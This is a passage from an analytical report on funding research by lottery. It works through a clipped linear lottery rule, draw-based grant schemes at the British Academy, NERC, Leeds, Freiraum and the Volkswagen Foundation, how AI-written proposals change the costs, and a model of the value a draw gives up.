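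In the paper's example, four proposals compete for two awards, the slope is 2 and the intercept is −0.6. The odds are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to two. The two middle proposals must have scores of 0.4 and 0.7, since 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8. Any score of 0.3 or less gives a proposal no chance, and any score of 0.8 or more guarantees an award.

Suppose the other two scores are 0.1 and 0.9. If the second proposal's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the intercept falls to −0.7 so that the chances still add up to two. The second proposal's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the third's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Extra money never lowers any proposal's odds under this rule. If the second score stays at 0.4 but the funder can afford a third award, the intercept rises to 0 and the odds become 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1.

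To run the draw, the funder can lay the odds end to end along a line. In the original example, the second proposal covers 0 to 0.2, the third 0.2 to 1, and the fourth 1 to 2. The funder picks a random number between 0 and 1, then funds the proposals at that point and at the point 1 further along. If the number is 0.15, the second and fourth proposals win. The draw is easy to document because it needs only one random number, however many proposals there are.

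The slope, w, determines how many proposals face a draw. Only scores within a band of width 1/w can have odds between 0 and 1, so a slope of 2 gives a band half as wide as the whole scale. A flatter line limits each reviewer's influence but widens the band.

Limiting that influence can require a very large draw. Suppose three reviewers grade each proposal from 1 to 10, and the funder wants no single point from one reviewer to change a proposal's odds by more than 0.05. That point moves the average by a third of a point, so the odds can rise by only 0.15 for each point of the average. The odds would then rise from 0 to 1 over a range of 6.7 points, and the draw would include nearly everyone. With ten reviewers, the same limit would require a range of only two points.

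Goldberg and colleagues measure the loss from the rule by how much lower the winners' total score is than under a plain ranking. With k awards and n proposals, their proof implies that the expected loss is at most k(1 − k/n)/(4w). For the example, this limit is 0.125, and the actual loss with outer scores of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.06. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that for any slope of at least one half, no equally stable rule can improve on the general limit by more than a fraction k/n, which is a tenth if a funder supports 10% of proposals.

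This measure treats reviewers' scores as the true value of the research. A plain ranking loses no quality by this measure, so a funder that accepts it cannot expect the clipped linear lottery to fund better research. The lottery's benefits are stability and similar odds for proposals with similar scores. If the scores are poor predictors of how the research will turn out, the lottery loses less quality than calculated.

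The rule can also conflict with ex post validity. If the funder gives each proposal a very narrow interval, nearly every proposal is clearly better or worse than the next, and only a strict ranking is valid. But under a strict ranking, the odds of funding jump from 0 to 1 at the funding line. The funder can avoid this conflict by calling a proposal clearly better only when its score is higher by more than 1/w. Two proposals that far apart can never both be in the draw, so ex post validity always holds.

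### Choosing between the rules

MERIT suits a funder that trusts its reviewers to say which proposals are clearly better, but not to grade how much better they are. If the funder trusts the grading scale and mainly wants to stop a single harsh or generous reviewer from deciding an award, the clipped linear lottery is a better fit. It is also easier to explain to applicants, because a higher score never means lower odds and anyone can draw the line on a graph. MERIT's odds come from an optimisation that applicants could not easily check by hand. MERIT also assumes that all proposals ask for the same amount of money, which is true of a scheme like Explorer Grants but not of many others.

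Some funders collect too little information for either rule. According to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)*, reviewers for the British Academy's small grants judge only whether an application is good enough and don't score it. New Zealand's three yes-or-no votes could serve as a score, but that score would have only four possible values, so one changed vote could still change a proposal's odds a lot.

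Neither rule can correct mistakes in the reviewers' scores. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC, 2025) says that its own draw likewise cannot remove any bias in how reviewers had already sorted applications into bands.

No funder is known to use either rule. All the tests so far are simulations. Many of them use reviews from past competitions, in which reviewers did not know that their grades would be used to set odds. Goldberg and colleagues have yet to study whether smoother odds would shorten panels' arguments over borderline proposals, or whether applicants would see these odds as fairer than a pool with equal odds.

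## Britain: who applies and who wins under a draw

A draw can change who applies for a grant as well as who wins one. Simulations that reuse old competitions miss the effect on who applies, because their set of applicants is fixed. The best evidence comes from the British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, which has awarded its small grants by draw since 2022. Applications have risen by about 70%, and a larger share of awards goes to researchers from ethnic minorities. Much of the increase in that share comes from a change in who applies rather than in how the Academy chooses among applicants.

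### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy's Small Research Grants pay up to £10,000 over two years for the direct costs of a project, such as travel or research assistance, but not for the applicant's own time. Under the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, assessors decide whether a proposal is good enough on five criteria: the quality and interest of the research, the applicant's track record, the methods, the timescale and the costs. Unlike New Zealand's panels, they know who the applicant is. Every proposal that passes enters a draw with the same odds.

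The Academy tells applicants who fail the screen which criteria they did not meet. It tells those who lose the draw that their proposals were fundable but the money ran out. Applicants who lose the draw may resubmit the same proposal once, though new assessors could still reject it. Since the 2026-27 round, they have had to skip a round first.

Swain (2022), in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method*, explained that the Academy introduced the draw because it expected less work for assessors, applicants and university research offices, and less room for unconscious bias. Unsuccessful applicants would also receive feedback for the first time. The small-grants trial was due to last three years, but in April 2025 the Academy extended it to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what two-year grants had produced. In autumn 2024 the Academy had also begun using a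 draw for the seed funding it gives to early-career researchers.

Chance plays a much larger part in Britain than in New Zealand. In its 2025 round, the British Academy received 1,200 applications and made 212 awards. The Academy says 60% of applicants pass the screen in a typical round. At that rate, about 720 would have entered the pool, each with a 29% chance of an award. Assessors would have rejected about 480 applications, and about 510 would have lost in the draw, or about half of all unsuccessful applications. In New Zealand, the draw accounted for only 9%. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, has put the pass rate nearer 50%, which would lower the British share to about 40%.

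The next round was similar. For 2025-26, the British Academy reported more than 1,200 applications, 244 awards and a success rate of 19%.

### A change in applicants or a change in winners

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives each ethnic group's share of applications and awards before and after the draw began. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports broader figures from Shah, covering four rounds. A group's relative success is its share of awards divided by its share of applications. A value of 1 means that its members win at the average rate for all applicants.

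| Group | Source | Share of applications | Share of awards | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | British Academy | 13% to 19% | 11% to 17% | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Black or Black British | British Academy | 3% to 4% | 2% to 3% | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| All non-white applicants | Times Higher Education | 25% to 35% | 19% to 34% | 0.76 to 0.97 |

Asian and Asian British scholars' share of awards rose by six percentage points. About five of those points came from their larger share of applications, which would have raised their share of awards from 11% to about 16% even if their relative success had stayed at 0.85. The remaining point is too small to interpret because the Academy rounds its percentages, so their relative success before the draw could have been anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92. The rounding makes the comparison useless for Black scholars.

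Shah's figures suggest a larger change in who wins. By the same calculation, the change in applicants alone would have raised the non-white share of awards from 19% to about 27%, but the share reached 34%. The change in applicants therefore accounts for only about half of the rise.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Subtracting Asian and Black scholars from the non-white total leaves a group whose share of applications rose from 9% to 12% while its share of awards rose from 6% to 14%. There is no obvious reason why a draw would help this group so much more than the others. The two sources may define their categories differently or cover different rounds. Luck also matters, because when 212 awards are drawn from a pool of 720, a group that makes up 17% of the pool could easily win a share of awards four percentage points above or below that in a single round.

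In the long run, a fair draw gives each group the same share of awards as its share of the pool. If Asian scholars still win slightly less often than average, the difference must arise at the screen. A relative success of 0.89 there would mean that about 54% of them pass, compared with 60% of all applicants. We cannot tell from these figures whether assessors are biased against Asian scholars or whether their proposals differ in other ways, for example because more of them are first-time applicants.

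The pattern is different for institutions. The Academy says that applications from researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London did not change, presumably meaning their share of the total, while the share of awards going to them or to independent scholars rose from 85% to 87%. That would be a very small change in who wins. The Academy also points to universities that had rarely or never held one of these grants before, such as Abertay and Northampton, but such a list would probably have grown under ordinary review too, since every round adds winners.

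Shah told Times Higher Education that he had not expected the draw to change the pool of applicants. He thought people who had previously ruled themselves out had taken it as a signal that the Academy was open to them. He also said the Academy had funded a wider range of projects under the draw, including more that "go against the stream", but gave no figures.

### Why more people applied

Applications rose as soon as the draw began. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports 1,702 applications in the first two rounds, 32% more than in the year before. By 2025 a single round attracted over 1,100, compared with about 600 before the draw.

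The draw is one possible cause, since less predictable selection should encourage people who expect to lose an ordinary ranking to apply. But other things changed in the same years. ChatGPT appeared less than three months after the Academy announced the draw, and made applications much quicker to write. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System* reports that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, now use generative AI to prepare their bids. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, says that British research finances have tightened, which leaves fewer grants in some areas and puts researchers under more pressure to win them. The ethnic make-up of university staff may also have changed, which would alter the mix of applicants to any scheme.

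Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, tried to separate the effect of the draw from these other causes. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the small grants with two other Academy schemes, the Postdoctoral and Mid-Career Fellowships, before and after 2022. Suppose Asian scholars' share of applicants rose by six points for the small grants and by two points for the fellowships. The method would attribute two of the six points to changes across British academia and the other four to the draw.

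They found about 500 more applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group they examined, both inside and outside the Russell Group of large research universities. The rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian scholars, so white scholars made up a smaller share of applicants than before.

This is better evidence than the Academy's before-and-after figures, but it assumes that everything except the draw affected applications for small grants and fellowships equally, which may not be true. The Academy tells applicants for small grants to ask their own university for money first. If universities cut their travel budgets, more historians will need £10,000 for archive visits, but they will not necessarily want a fellowship. AI tools may also increase applications more for schemes with short forms than for those with long ones.

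The draw also came with other changes, including new feedback for applicants. A researcher who knows that her proposal was fundable has good reason to submit it again. Around 500 people lose each draw, so resubmissions alone could account for a good part of the increase. The new rule that makes them wait a round may show how much, because it should reduce resubmissions without discouraging newcomers.

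### Work for assessors and a larger experiment

The Academy introduced the draw partly to reduce assessors' work. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, said in 2025 that the draw had done so. Neither organisation has published hours or costs. Assessors probably spend less time on each proposal if they only have to decide whether it is good enough. But the number of proposals has risen by about 70%, so total work has fallen only if the time spent on each one has dropped by more than about 40%.

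The same growth makes the scheme far more useful for research. Barnett and Clarke, who worked on the New Zealand trial, have been analysing the Academy's results too. Explorer Grants would need about 40 years to gather enough researchers to detect a 20% increase in publications, whereas the Academy's draws include that many every year. By 2028, the Academy's trial might detect an increase as small as 7%, if humanities scholars' publication rates vary no more than those of health researchers and most applicants take part.

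Researchers at Oxford and at City St George's, University of London, are now seeking applicants' permission to track their past and future publications. The Academy asks for it soon after they apply, before anyone knows the result, so losing the draw can't make applicants less willing to agree. A harder problem is that the grant, £10,000 in expenses, may have little effect on how much a scholar publishes.

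### The Pushing the Frontiers analysis

The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) provides a test of whether a draw reduces bias when applicant numbers stay the same. It is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. In 2023 NERC merged two grant schemes into one called Pushing the Frontiers. Panels sort the applications into bands. NERC funds every application in the top band, draws lots in the band below and rejects the rest.

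UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* compared four rounds of the new scheme with four rounds of its predecessors. The number of applications barely changed, from about 605 to 606, probably because NERC limits how many each university can submit. But the share from ethnic groups other than white rose from 6.5% to 9.7%, and the share from people who declared a disability rose from 1.7% to 5.8%. UKRI does not attribute either change to the draw, since the population of eligible researchers may have changed and other efforts to widen participation were under way.

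Under the old schemes, 25% of applications from white researchers won funding, compared with 9% of those from other ethnic groups. This 16-point gap was the only one in either period too large to put down to chance. To see how large a gap could arise by chance alone, UKRI shuffled the applicants' ethnicities at random 10,000 times, breaking any link between ethnicity and outcome, and recorded the gap each time.

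Under Pushing the Frontiers, the gap was about nine points. In a plain-language summary, UKRI (2025) describes the new scheme's gaps as typically about half the size of the earlier ones. However, each change was small enough to have arisen by chance. All three gaps shrank, which would happen one time in eight if nothing had changed.

### Running the same draw again

A draw can look fairer than it is because of who happens to win. Suppose a pool contains ten proposals, two of them from women, and the funder can pay for five. Both women will win 22% of the time, only one will win 56% of the time, and neither will win 22% of the time. If both win, the success rate is 100% for women and 38% for men, though everyone had the same odds.

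UKRI therefore kept the panels' bands and had a computer repeat the draw many times. This resembles what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, except that a real draw had also taken place. The real draw was near one end of the simulated range. It had favoured applicants from ethnic minorities and those with disabilities about as much as it could have, and had also favoured women. The table shows the gaps in award rates, in percentage points, with the earlier disability and sex gaps calculated from the published rates.

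| Compared groups | Earlier schemes | New scheme, with a more typical draw | New scheme, as it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and other ethnic groups | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| No declared disability and declared disability | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Men and women | 3 | 4 | 2 |

With a more typical draw, the ethnicity gap would have shrunk by four points instead of seven, and the gap between men and women would not have shrunk at all. Only about 60 applications came from ethnic minority researchers, so one or two awards make the difference between a gap of nine points and one of 12.

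Even the four-point reduction may have had little to do with the draw. NERC funded about 23% of applications under the old schemes and about 18% under the new one. If every group's award rate had fallen by the same proportion, the 16-point gap would have shrunk to about 13 points anyway. Relative award rates are a better comparison. Minority applicants won 36% as often as white applicants under the old schemes and 53% as often under the new one, but a more typical draw would have left the second figure below 40%. The disability gap shrank by more than the lower success rate can explain, but only about ten applications to the old schemes came from people who had declared a disability, so one more award would have changed the earlier gap by about ten points.

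NERC also changed its scoring when it introduced the draw, and the two sets of rounds were in different years. UKRI concludes that there is some evidence of less bias under the new scheme, but that the difference is small and depended heavily on the outcome of the draw. That conclusion seems fair, if slightly generous.

### Bias at the screen

UKRI also simulated two larger draws, one that included the top band and another that included every proposal the panels had judged fundable, as in New Zealand and at the British Academy. Neither could have closed the gaps, because the panels had given a disproportionate number of minority applicants scores too low to enter even the largest draw.

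To reduce bias at that stage, a funder has to change the review. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, another part of UKRI, tried hiding applicants' names from reviewers in its New Horizons scheme. UKRI's *Using statistics to better understand researcher funding outcomes* found that ethnic minority researchers' odds of success there were 32% lower than those of white researchers. If 30% of white applicants won, about 23% of ethnic minority applicants would.

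New Horizons received 1,203 applications in its first round. Reviewers and the panel judged them without seeing the applicants' names. After ranking the proposals, the panel learned who the applicants were and assessed whether each team could deliver the work, but it did not change the ranking. Across two rounds, differences in award rates between groups tended to be smaller than in comparable schemes with named applicants, most clearly for ethnicity. UKRI warns that the schemes differed in other ways and that two rounds are too few to generalise from.

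A funder can combine anonymity with a draw, as happens in New Zealand. The British Academy would find this harder because an applicant's track record is one of its five criteria.

### UKRI's decision to look elsewhere

*A year in metascience (2025)* concluded from simulations and trials that there was not enough evidence to call draws near the funding line a highly effective tool. The report came from the UK Metascience Unit, which UKRI and the government run together to study how to fund research better. In an earlier policy statement, UKRI had said it was exploring greater use of partial randomisation, after NERC's scheme and a pilot across several research councils.

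Coe summarises its reasoning in *Metascience comes of age*. Deciding which proposals enter the draw involves the same flawed judgments as any other review. If reviewers score two proposals 0.2 of a mark apart, they have still found some difference between them. A funder that ignores that difference has no obvious reason to take account of a difference of one mark, or ten.

The first point fits the NERC results. The second is weaker, because a funder can compare the gap in marks with how much reviewers disagree, as the Swiss model does. Other reviewers might often reverse a gap of 0.2, but probably not a gap of ten marks.

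In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, including limits on applications where demand is high, a first sift by its own staff, and more schemes in which applicants review one another. None of the eight introduces a draw. UKRI wants to halve the time it takes to process applications by 2031, and already has more of them than it can easily handle. A draw could add to that load if it attracts as many extra applicants as the British Academy's figures suggest.

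### How applicants at Leeds saw the draw

The University of Leeds tried a draw in 2023 for a £400,000 internal fund to improve working life in research. Pairs of reviewers answered yes or no to six questions about each proposal, such as whether the aims were clear and the costs appropriate. The university funded proposals with six yeses and entered those with five in a draw. For *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram asked everyone involved what they thought.

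It received 32 applications. Six were follow-ups to earlier pilot projects and were exempt from the draw, and five of these won funding. Of the other 26, reviewers rejected 14, six won funding outright and six entered the draw. The first application drawn had a large budget and used up the remaining money, so the draw decided only one award.

Twelve applicants to the Leeds scheme replied to the survey. Seven said the draw had not affected their decision to apply, three said it had put them off, and none said it had attracted them. Applications fell from 35 the year before to 32. These results are compatible with the British Academy's experience, since a survey of applicants cannot include anyone who stayed away, and the Leeds scheme was open only to colleagues. But they suggest that a draw can discourage some people while it encourages others.

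Four applicants were not at all convinced by the university's reasons for using a draw, including two who had won funding. They mainly objected that a careful proposal should not depend on luck. One was frustrated that a weaker proposal could win while a better one lost. Another argued that equal odds are not always fair, because a draw, unlike a panel, cannot make allowances for applicants who face more disadvantages. A reviewer made a similar point about early-career researchers, to whom panels sometimes give the benefit of the doubt. Swiss panels may have done something similar for women.

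Others worried about quality. Two applicants thought yes-or-no questions might set a lower bar than a graded scale. One reviewer found it "really dissatisfying and wrong" that the proposals they considered strongest had lost while merely adequate ones had won. Reviewers could not record that difference on the form, and several asked for a scale with more points.

The draw may also have changed how reviewers judged proposals. One reviewer knew that every extra proposal in the pool would reduce the odds for the others, which encourages stricter screening. Another, when unsure how to answer a question, hoped that the proposal would still get a chance in the draw, which encourages looser screening. A funder therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will apply the same standard as before.

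Reviewers did not save time either. Four of the seven who replied said they spent as long as they would have under the old system, and the other three could not say. Staff found the round easier to run. They needed 14 reviewers instead of 20, and every review came back complete, whereas 15 were missing the year before. But the university had also cut the number of reviewers per application from three to two, which would have reduced the work even without a draw.

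These replies are better evidence of how people react to the idea of a draw than of how it feels to lose one. At most two of the 12 applicants could have lost in the draw, because the other ten had either won funding or failed the screen. The much larger survey in New Zealand, where most applicants accepted a draw for Explorer Grants, included only five people who had lost in a draw.

The Leeds team had also planned to check the winners' gender, ethnicity, disability and career stage, and to repeat the draw if the result favoured an already privileged group. They never needed to repeat it, but doing so would have made the odds unequal, because a winner from such a group could have lost the award in the second draw. A funder that wants to favour some applicants can openly set their odds higher in advance, which is easier to defend than repeating a draw until the result looks right.

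Some applicants could not tell from their rejection letters whether they had failed the screen or lost the draw. The letter to those who had lost the draw said their proposal was fundable but "came below the threshold of available funds", which sounds like a low ranking. Shah had heard that early-career researchers found it easier to tell their departments about losing a draw than about an ordinary rejection, but they can only tell their departments this if the funder makes clear that they lost a draw.

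## Germany: a draw before review or beside a jury

In New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain, applicants write full proposals and reviewers read them before the draw. One German funder holds the draw first and asks only the winners for a full proposal, which saves most applicants most of the work. Another used both a jury and a draw to select projects from the same shortlist, then compared how the two sets of projects turned out.

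### Freiraum: a draw for the right to apply

Feliciani and colleagues knew of a draw before review only as a proposal, but Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education now uses one. Its Freiraum ("open space") programme funds new ideas in university teaching rather than research. About 280,000 people can apply, and the foundation expected a very high number of applications, according to the Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*. In the first round, in 2022, the foundation accepted the first 600 proposals and then closed its portal. It replaced this system with a draw in 2023.

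In 2024, 6,033 people sent in an expression of interest of up to 1,500 characters, or about 200 words. The foundation removed ineligible and near-identical entries and drew 500 of the remaining 5,792. The winners had seven weeks to write a proposal six times as long, and 461 did so. Two academics and a student reviewed each proposal, and a committee funded 152 projects with up to €400,000 each. An eligible applicant had a 9% chance of being drawn, and those drawn had a 30% chance of a grant.

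*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) compared the three rounds. Women made up 40.8% of applicants in 2022, 44.7% in 2023 and 45.1% in 2024. Their share of awards rose more, from 38.0% to 46.6% and then 47.4%.

The baseline is the first-come, first-served round, not ordinary peer review. A race to submit favours people who can drop everything to write, so replacing it with almost any other procedure might have brought in more women. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect only an increase. With the usual two-tailed tests, the rise in women's share of applications is still statistically significant, but the rise in their share of awards is not.

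A fair draw cannot favour the women who enter it. If female applicants had done as well relative to men as in 2022, their larger numbers would have given them about 42% of the awards in 2024. The other five percentage points of their share came from the review stage or from luck, and with only 152 awards, luck could explain all five.

### The estimated saving

Luebber and colleagues estimated that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million, mostly in applicants' time, and that ordinary review would have cost €13.13 million, so the draw saved 68%. They valued an hour at €40 and added the foundation's administrative costs. In surveys, applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on an expression of interest and 72 hours on a full proposal. Reviewers spent just under two hours on each proposal.

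By their own averages, the 6,033 expressions of interest took 11 hours each and cost about €2.6 million, well over half the total for this procedure. This suggests that the number of applicants has a considerable effect on the cost, though they write that it has little.

The €13.13 million figure depends on how many people would have written a full proposal without a draw. The researchers estimated about 4,200 by asking applicants how likely they would have been to write one. Only 15% of applicants gave usable replies, and their answers didn't commit them to anything. With 4,200 proposals, fewer than 4% would have won, which might have put many people off. Still, ordinary review would have cost as little as the draw only if it had attracted fewer than about 1,400 proposals, about a third of the estimate.

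The choice of comparison matters more. Many funders already ask for a short outline first and let reviewers decide who may submit a full proposal. Having two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every Freiraum expression of interest would have taken about 3,000 hours and added roughly €120,000, or 3%, to the cost of the round. Nearly all of the estimated saving therefore comes from the short first stage, which a funder can have without a draw. Luebber and colleagues simulated a two-stage procedure for their earlier proposal, *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first*, but the Freiraum estimate leaves it out.

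The draw does save reviewers' time, which may be a funder's scarcest resource. Those 3,000 hours would have come on top of the about 1,700 that academics spent on the full proposals. Applicants might also spend longer on an outline if they know someone will judge it.

### Draw first and review first compared

Applicants can spend a lot of time on proposals. Röbbecke and Simon (2023), in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*, cite an estimate that Australian researchers spent 550 years preparing 3,723 proposals for one health funder in 2012. The funder supported 21% of them, so applicants between them spent about eight months of work for each grant awarded.

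A simple example shows which part of a procedure saves the most time. Suppose 1,000 people want one of 50 grants. A full application takes ten days to write, the median estimate in New Zealand, and a short note takes one day. Each full application needs three half-day reviews. A yes-or-no screen takes half as long as a full review, and a reviewer can read 20 notes a day.

| Procedure | Days writing | Days reviewing | Total | Days per award |
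|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all full applications | 10,000 | 1,500 | 11,500 | 230 |
| Screen all full applications, then draw the winners | 10,000 | 750 | 10,750 | 215 |
| Draw 200 full applications, then review them | 10,000 | 300 | 10,300 | 206 |
| Draw 200 notes, then review full applications from those 200 | 3,000 | 300 | 3,300 | 66 |
| Two reviewers read each note and pick 200, then review full applications | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 | 68 |

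In this example, the large saving comes from holding the draw before applicants do most of their writing. A draw held after everyone has written a full application saves little, even if reviewers then read only a fifth of the applications.

The disadvantage is that the draw discards good and bad ideas alike. Of the 50 applications that the panel would have ranked highest, only ten on average get through a draw for 200 places. Reviewers who pick from the notes should keep more of them, unless they can learn nothing about an idea's promise from a short note.

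When told that roughly 4% would win either way, about half of Freiraum's applicants preferred the draw-first procedure and about half ordinary review. About 84% preferred the draw for the amount of work involved, but only 25% preferred it for the quality of the projects it would fund.

### Why AI-written proposals change the sums

The work of writing a proposal used to limit the number of applications, because few people will spend ten days on a poor chance of funding. Suppose AI tools cut the writing time in the example to two days, and 2,000 people apply instead of 1,000. Under ordinary review, applicants would spend 4,000 days in total instead of 10,000, but reviewers would spend 3,000 days instead of 1,500. If a draw first picked 200 applications to review, reviewing would take 300 days however many people entered. With AI tools, the case for a draw therefore rests less on saving applicants'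 time and more on saving reviewers' time.

The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 in the previous round, according to Research POP. AI is only one possible reason for the increase. The council had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their PhD to those up to ten years past it. That doubled the window and could explain the whole 60% rise, although people who have just finished a PhD may be less likely to apply. More applications also came from outside the European Union.

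Luebber and colleagues describe the council's current procedure, in which applicants submit a five-page synopsis and a 14-page proposal together, but panels never evaluate up to 65% of the longer documents. With 7,710 applications, that could spare reviewers from reading 5,000 proposals that applicants still have to write. A *Nature* report summarised by Research POP discusses a draw among the proposals that reviewers pick as the strongest. Such a draw would make the final choice easier, but reviewers would still have to assess every applicant first.

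AI may also make proposals harder to tell apart. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula studied scores in the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships. About 5% of proposals now fall below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in previous years. Bulla and Mikula argue that, because of AI writing tools, how well a proposal reads no longer shows how good its science is, and that funders should consider lotteries.

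The change coincides with the spread of AI tools, but applicants may have improved for other reasons, or reviewers may have become more generous. Whatever the cause, bunched scores are less useful for ranking if reviewers disagree as much as before. In the earlier example of three reviewers with a reliability of 0.6, halving the variance between proposals would cut the reliability to 0.43. Bunched scores therefore support a larger draw among proposals that reviewers have already judged good, whereas rising application numbers support a draw before review.

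### What if a cheap draw attracts more entries?

One objection to a draw is that people will enter in large numbers if entering takes almost no effort. Freiraum received 4,918 expressions of interest in 2023 and 6,033 a year later, an increase of 23%. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used a similar draw for the past two rounds of Villum Experiment, also because demand had grown. If the draw itself adds to demand, a funder may have to keep lowering each applicant's chance of being drawn to limit the number of reviews.

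At about €430 of working time each, it would take some 21,000 extra entries, or 27,000 in total, to cancel Freiraum's estimated saving over the ordinary review that the researchers imagined. That total is more than four times the number of entries in 2024, but less than a tenth of the number of people who could apply.

The effect on quality could appear much sooner. Suppose another 1,000 people enter the example's draw with ideas generated in a few minutes. The original applicants would then win about 100 of the 200 places instead of all of them. Reviewers could reject the weak proposals later, but they would be choosing 50 grants from half as many serious proposals.

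The simplest remedy is to allow one entry per person, because AI cannot increase the number of eligible researchers, however many proposals it writes. Checking the text for duplicates is less dependable. Freiraum excludes identical or very similar entries from the same group, but an AI tool can easily reword an idea until it looks new. A funder could also require losing applicants to wait before entering again, as the British Academy does, or bar people who win a place and don't use it. In 2024, 39 of Freiraum's 500 places went unused.

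Some funders limit how many applications each university may submit. Luebber and colleagues object that this moves the work to the universities, whose internal selection may introduce its own biases. A quick expert reading of the notes would remove careless entries more directly, but it would use some of the reviewing time the draw was meant to save.

### A jury and a draw from one shortlist

Nobody has compared the quality of Freiraum's projects with that of the projects ordinary review would have chosen. Luebber and colleagues were not allowed to read the proposals, and could report only that reviewers found them about as good as expected. The Volkswagen Foundation compared projects chosen by draw with those chosen by a jury, which was not possible in New Zealand's experiment. The foundation's Experiment! scheme ran from 2013 to 2021 and funded risky ideas in the natural sciences, engineering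 and the life sciences with up to €120,000 each.

Applicants sent an anonymous outline of no more than 1,000 words, and staff drew up a shortlist. Until 2016 the jury chose all the winners. From 2017 it chose 15 to 20 winners and rejected any shortlisted proposals it thought unfit. Staff and jurors then drew an equal number from all the fundable proposals, using a toy bingo set that cost about US$50. The foundation increased the budget to pay for the extra grants, so the draw did not take funding away from the jury's choices.

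Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes the first draw. The foundation received 594 applications, and staff shortlisted 119. The jury rejected 34 of these and picked 17 of the remaining 85. One juror secured one of the 17 with a "wild card", a right to fund a proposal against the others' wishes. The foundation then drew 17 proposals from a drum containing all 85. The jury had already picked five of those, so the foundation funded 29 projects.

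The foundation kept the jury's picks in the lottery, so the drawn group was a random sample of all the proposals the jury considered fundable. It also never told winners how it had chosen them, so knowing the method could not affect how they worked or how colleagues treated them.

The two groups did about equally well. In *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Ulrike Bischler, who ran the scheme, told Knoke that 60% of the projects in each group had led to publications, and that the groups did not differ in numbers of articles or patent applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), an account of a talk by Bischler, adds that the effects on later funding and careers were very similar.

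The comparison is too small to rule out a useful advantage for the jury. The scheme made 117 awards from 2017 onwards, about half by each method. With fewer than 60 projects in each group, the true publication rates could differ by 18 percentage points in either direction. By the formula that Stafford and colleagues used, a comparison of this size would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect they call moderate. Some projects won both ways, and counting them in both groups would make the groups look more alike.

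Publications are also a poor measure of success for this scheme because it accepted failure as a useful result. Bendiscioli and colleagues report that the evaluators therefore relied mainly on surveys and interviews. If one risky project in 20 produced a breakthrough, each group would contain about three breakthroughs, far too few to compare the groups.

The result also doesn't show how well staff and jurors reject weak proposals. They had already removed 509 of 594 applications before the first draw. The comparison suggests that the jury's favourites did not do much better than the other proposals it thought worth funding, which fits the American evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications.

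The draw may have changed who won. Women received one in six grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards. Knoke attributes this to younger researchers, who benefited from the draw and are more likely to be women. In Röbbecke and Simon's survey of winners, the share known to be under 40 rose from 29% to 49%, which is hard to attribute to chance. The share of women rose from eight of 48 respondents to 19 of 75, which could be chance. Both comparisons combine winners chosen by the jury with winners chosen by the draw, so it is unclear from them which method was responsible.

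The draw did not reduce the jury's workload, though it relieved jurors of some difficult choices. Applications rose from 544 in 2016 to 824 in 2021, but doubling the number of grants would probably have attracted more applicants anyway. Of 123 winners who answered the survey, 77% thought a draw encouraged people to propose risky research, and 70% feared it could select weaker projects. The evaluators did not survey the thousands of applicants who lost.

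## What a draw gains and costs when promise is hard to judge

If review scores contain any information about how a project will turn out, a draw discards some of it. The Volkswagen Foundation's comparison was too small to measure that loss, but a simple model can estimate it. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on what else the draw improves and why reviewers struggle to judge the proposals.

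### How much value a draw gives up

Suppose that scores and true value both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of ρ. If the winners are a fair sample of the top-scoring fraction p of proposals, their average value is

ρ · φ(t) / p

standard deviations above that of all proposals. Here t is the score that a fraction p of proposals exceed, and φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t.

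Suppose proposals' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with their value, and a funder can support 20 of 100 proposals. If it funds the top fifth by score, t is 0.84 and φ(t) is 0.28. The winners' scores average 0.28/0.2 = 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and their value averages 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the funder instead draws its winners at random from the top half, t is 0 and φ(t) is 0.40. Their scores then average 0.40/0.5 = 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and their value averages 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 above.

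In many fields a few projects produce most of the value. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value is normal, can represent this. If that logarithm has a standard deviation σ of 1.5, the best 1% of proposals hold about 20% of the total value. The winners' average value, as a multiple of the average for all proposals, is then

Φ(ρσ − t) / p,

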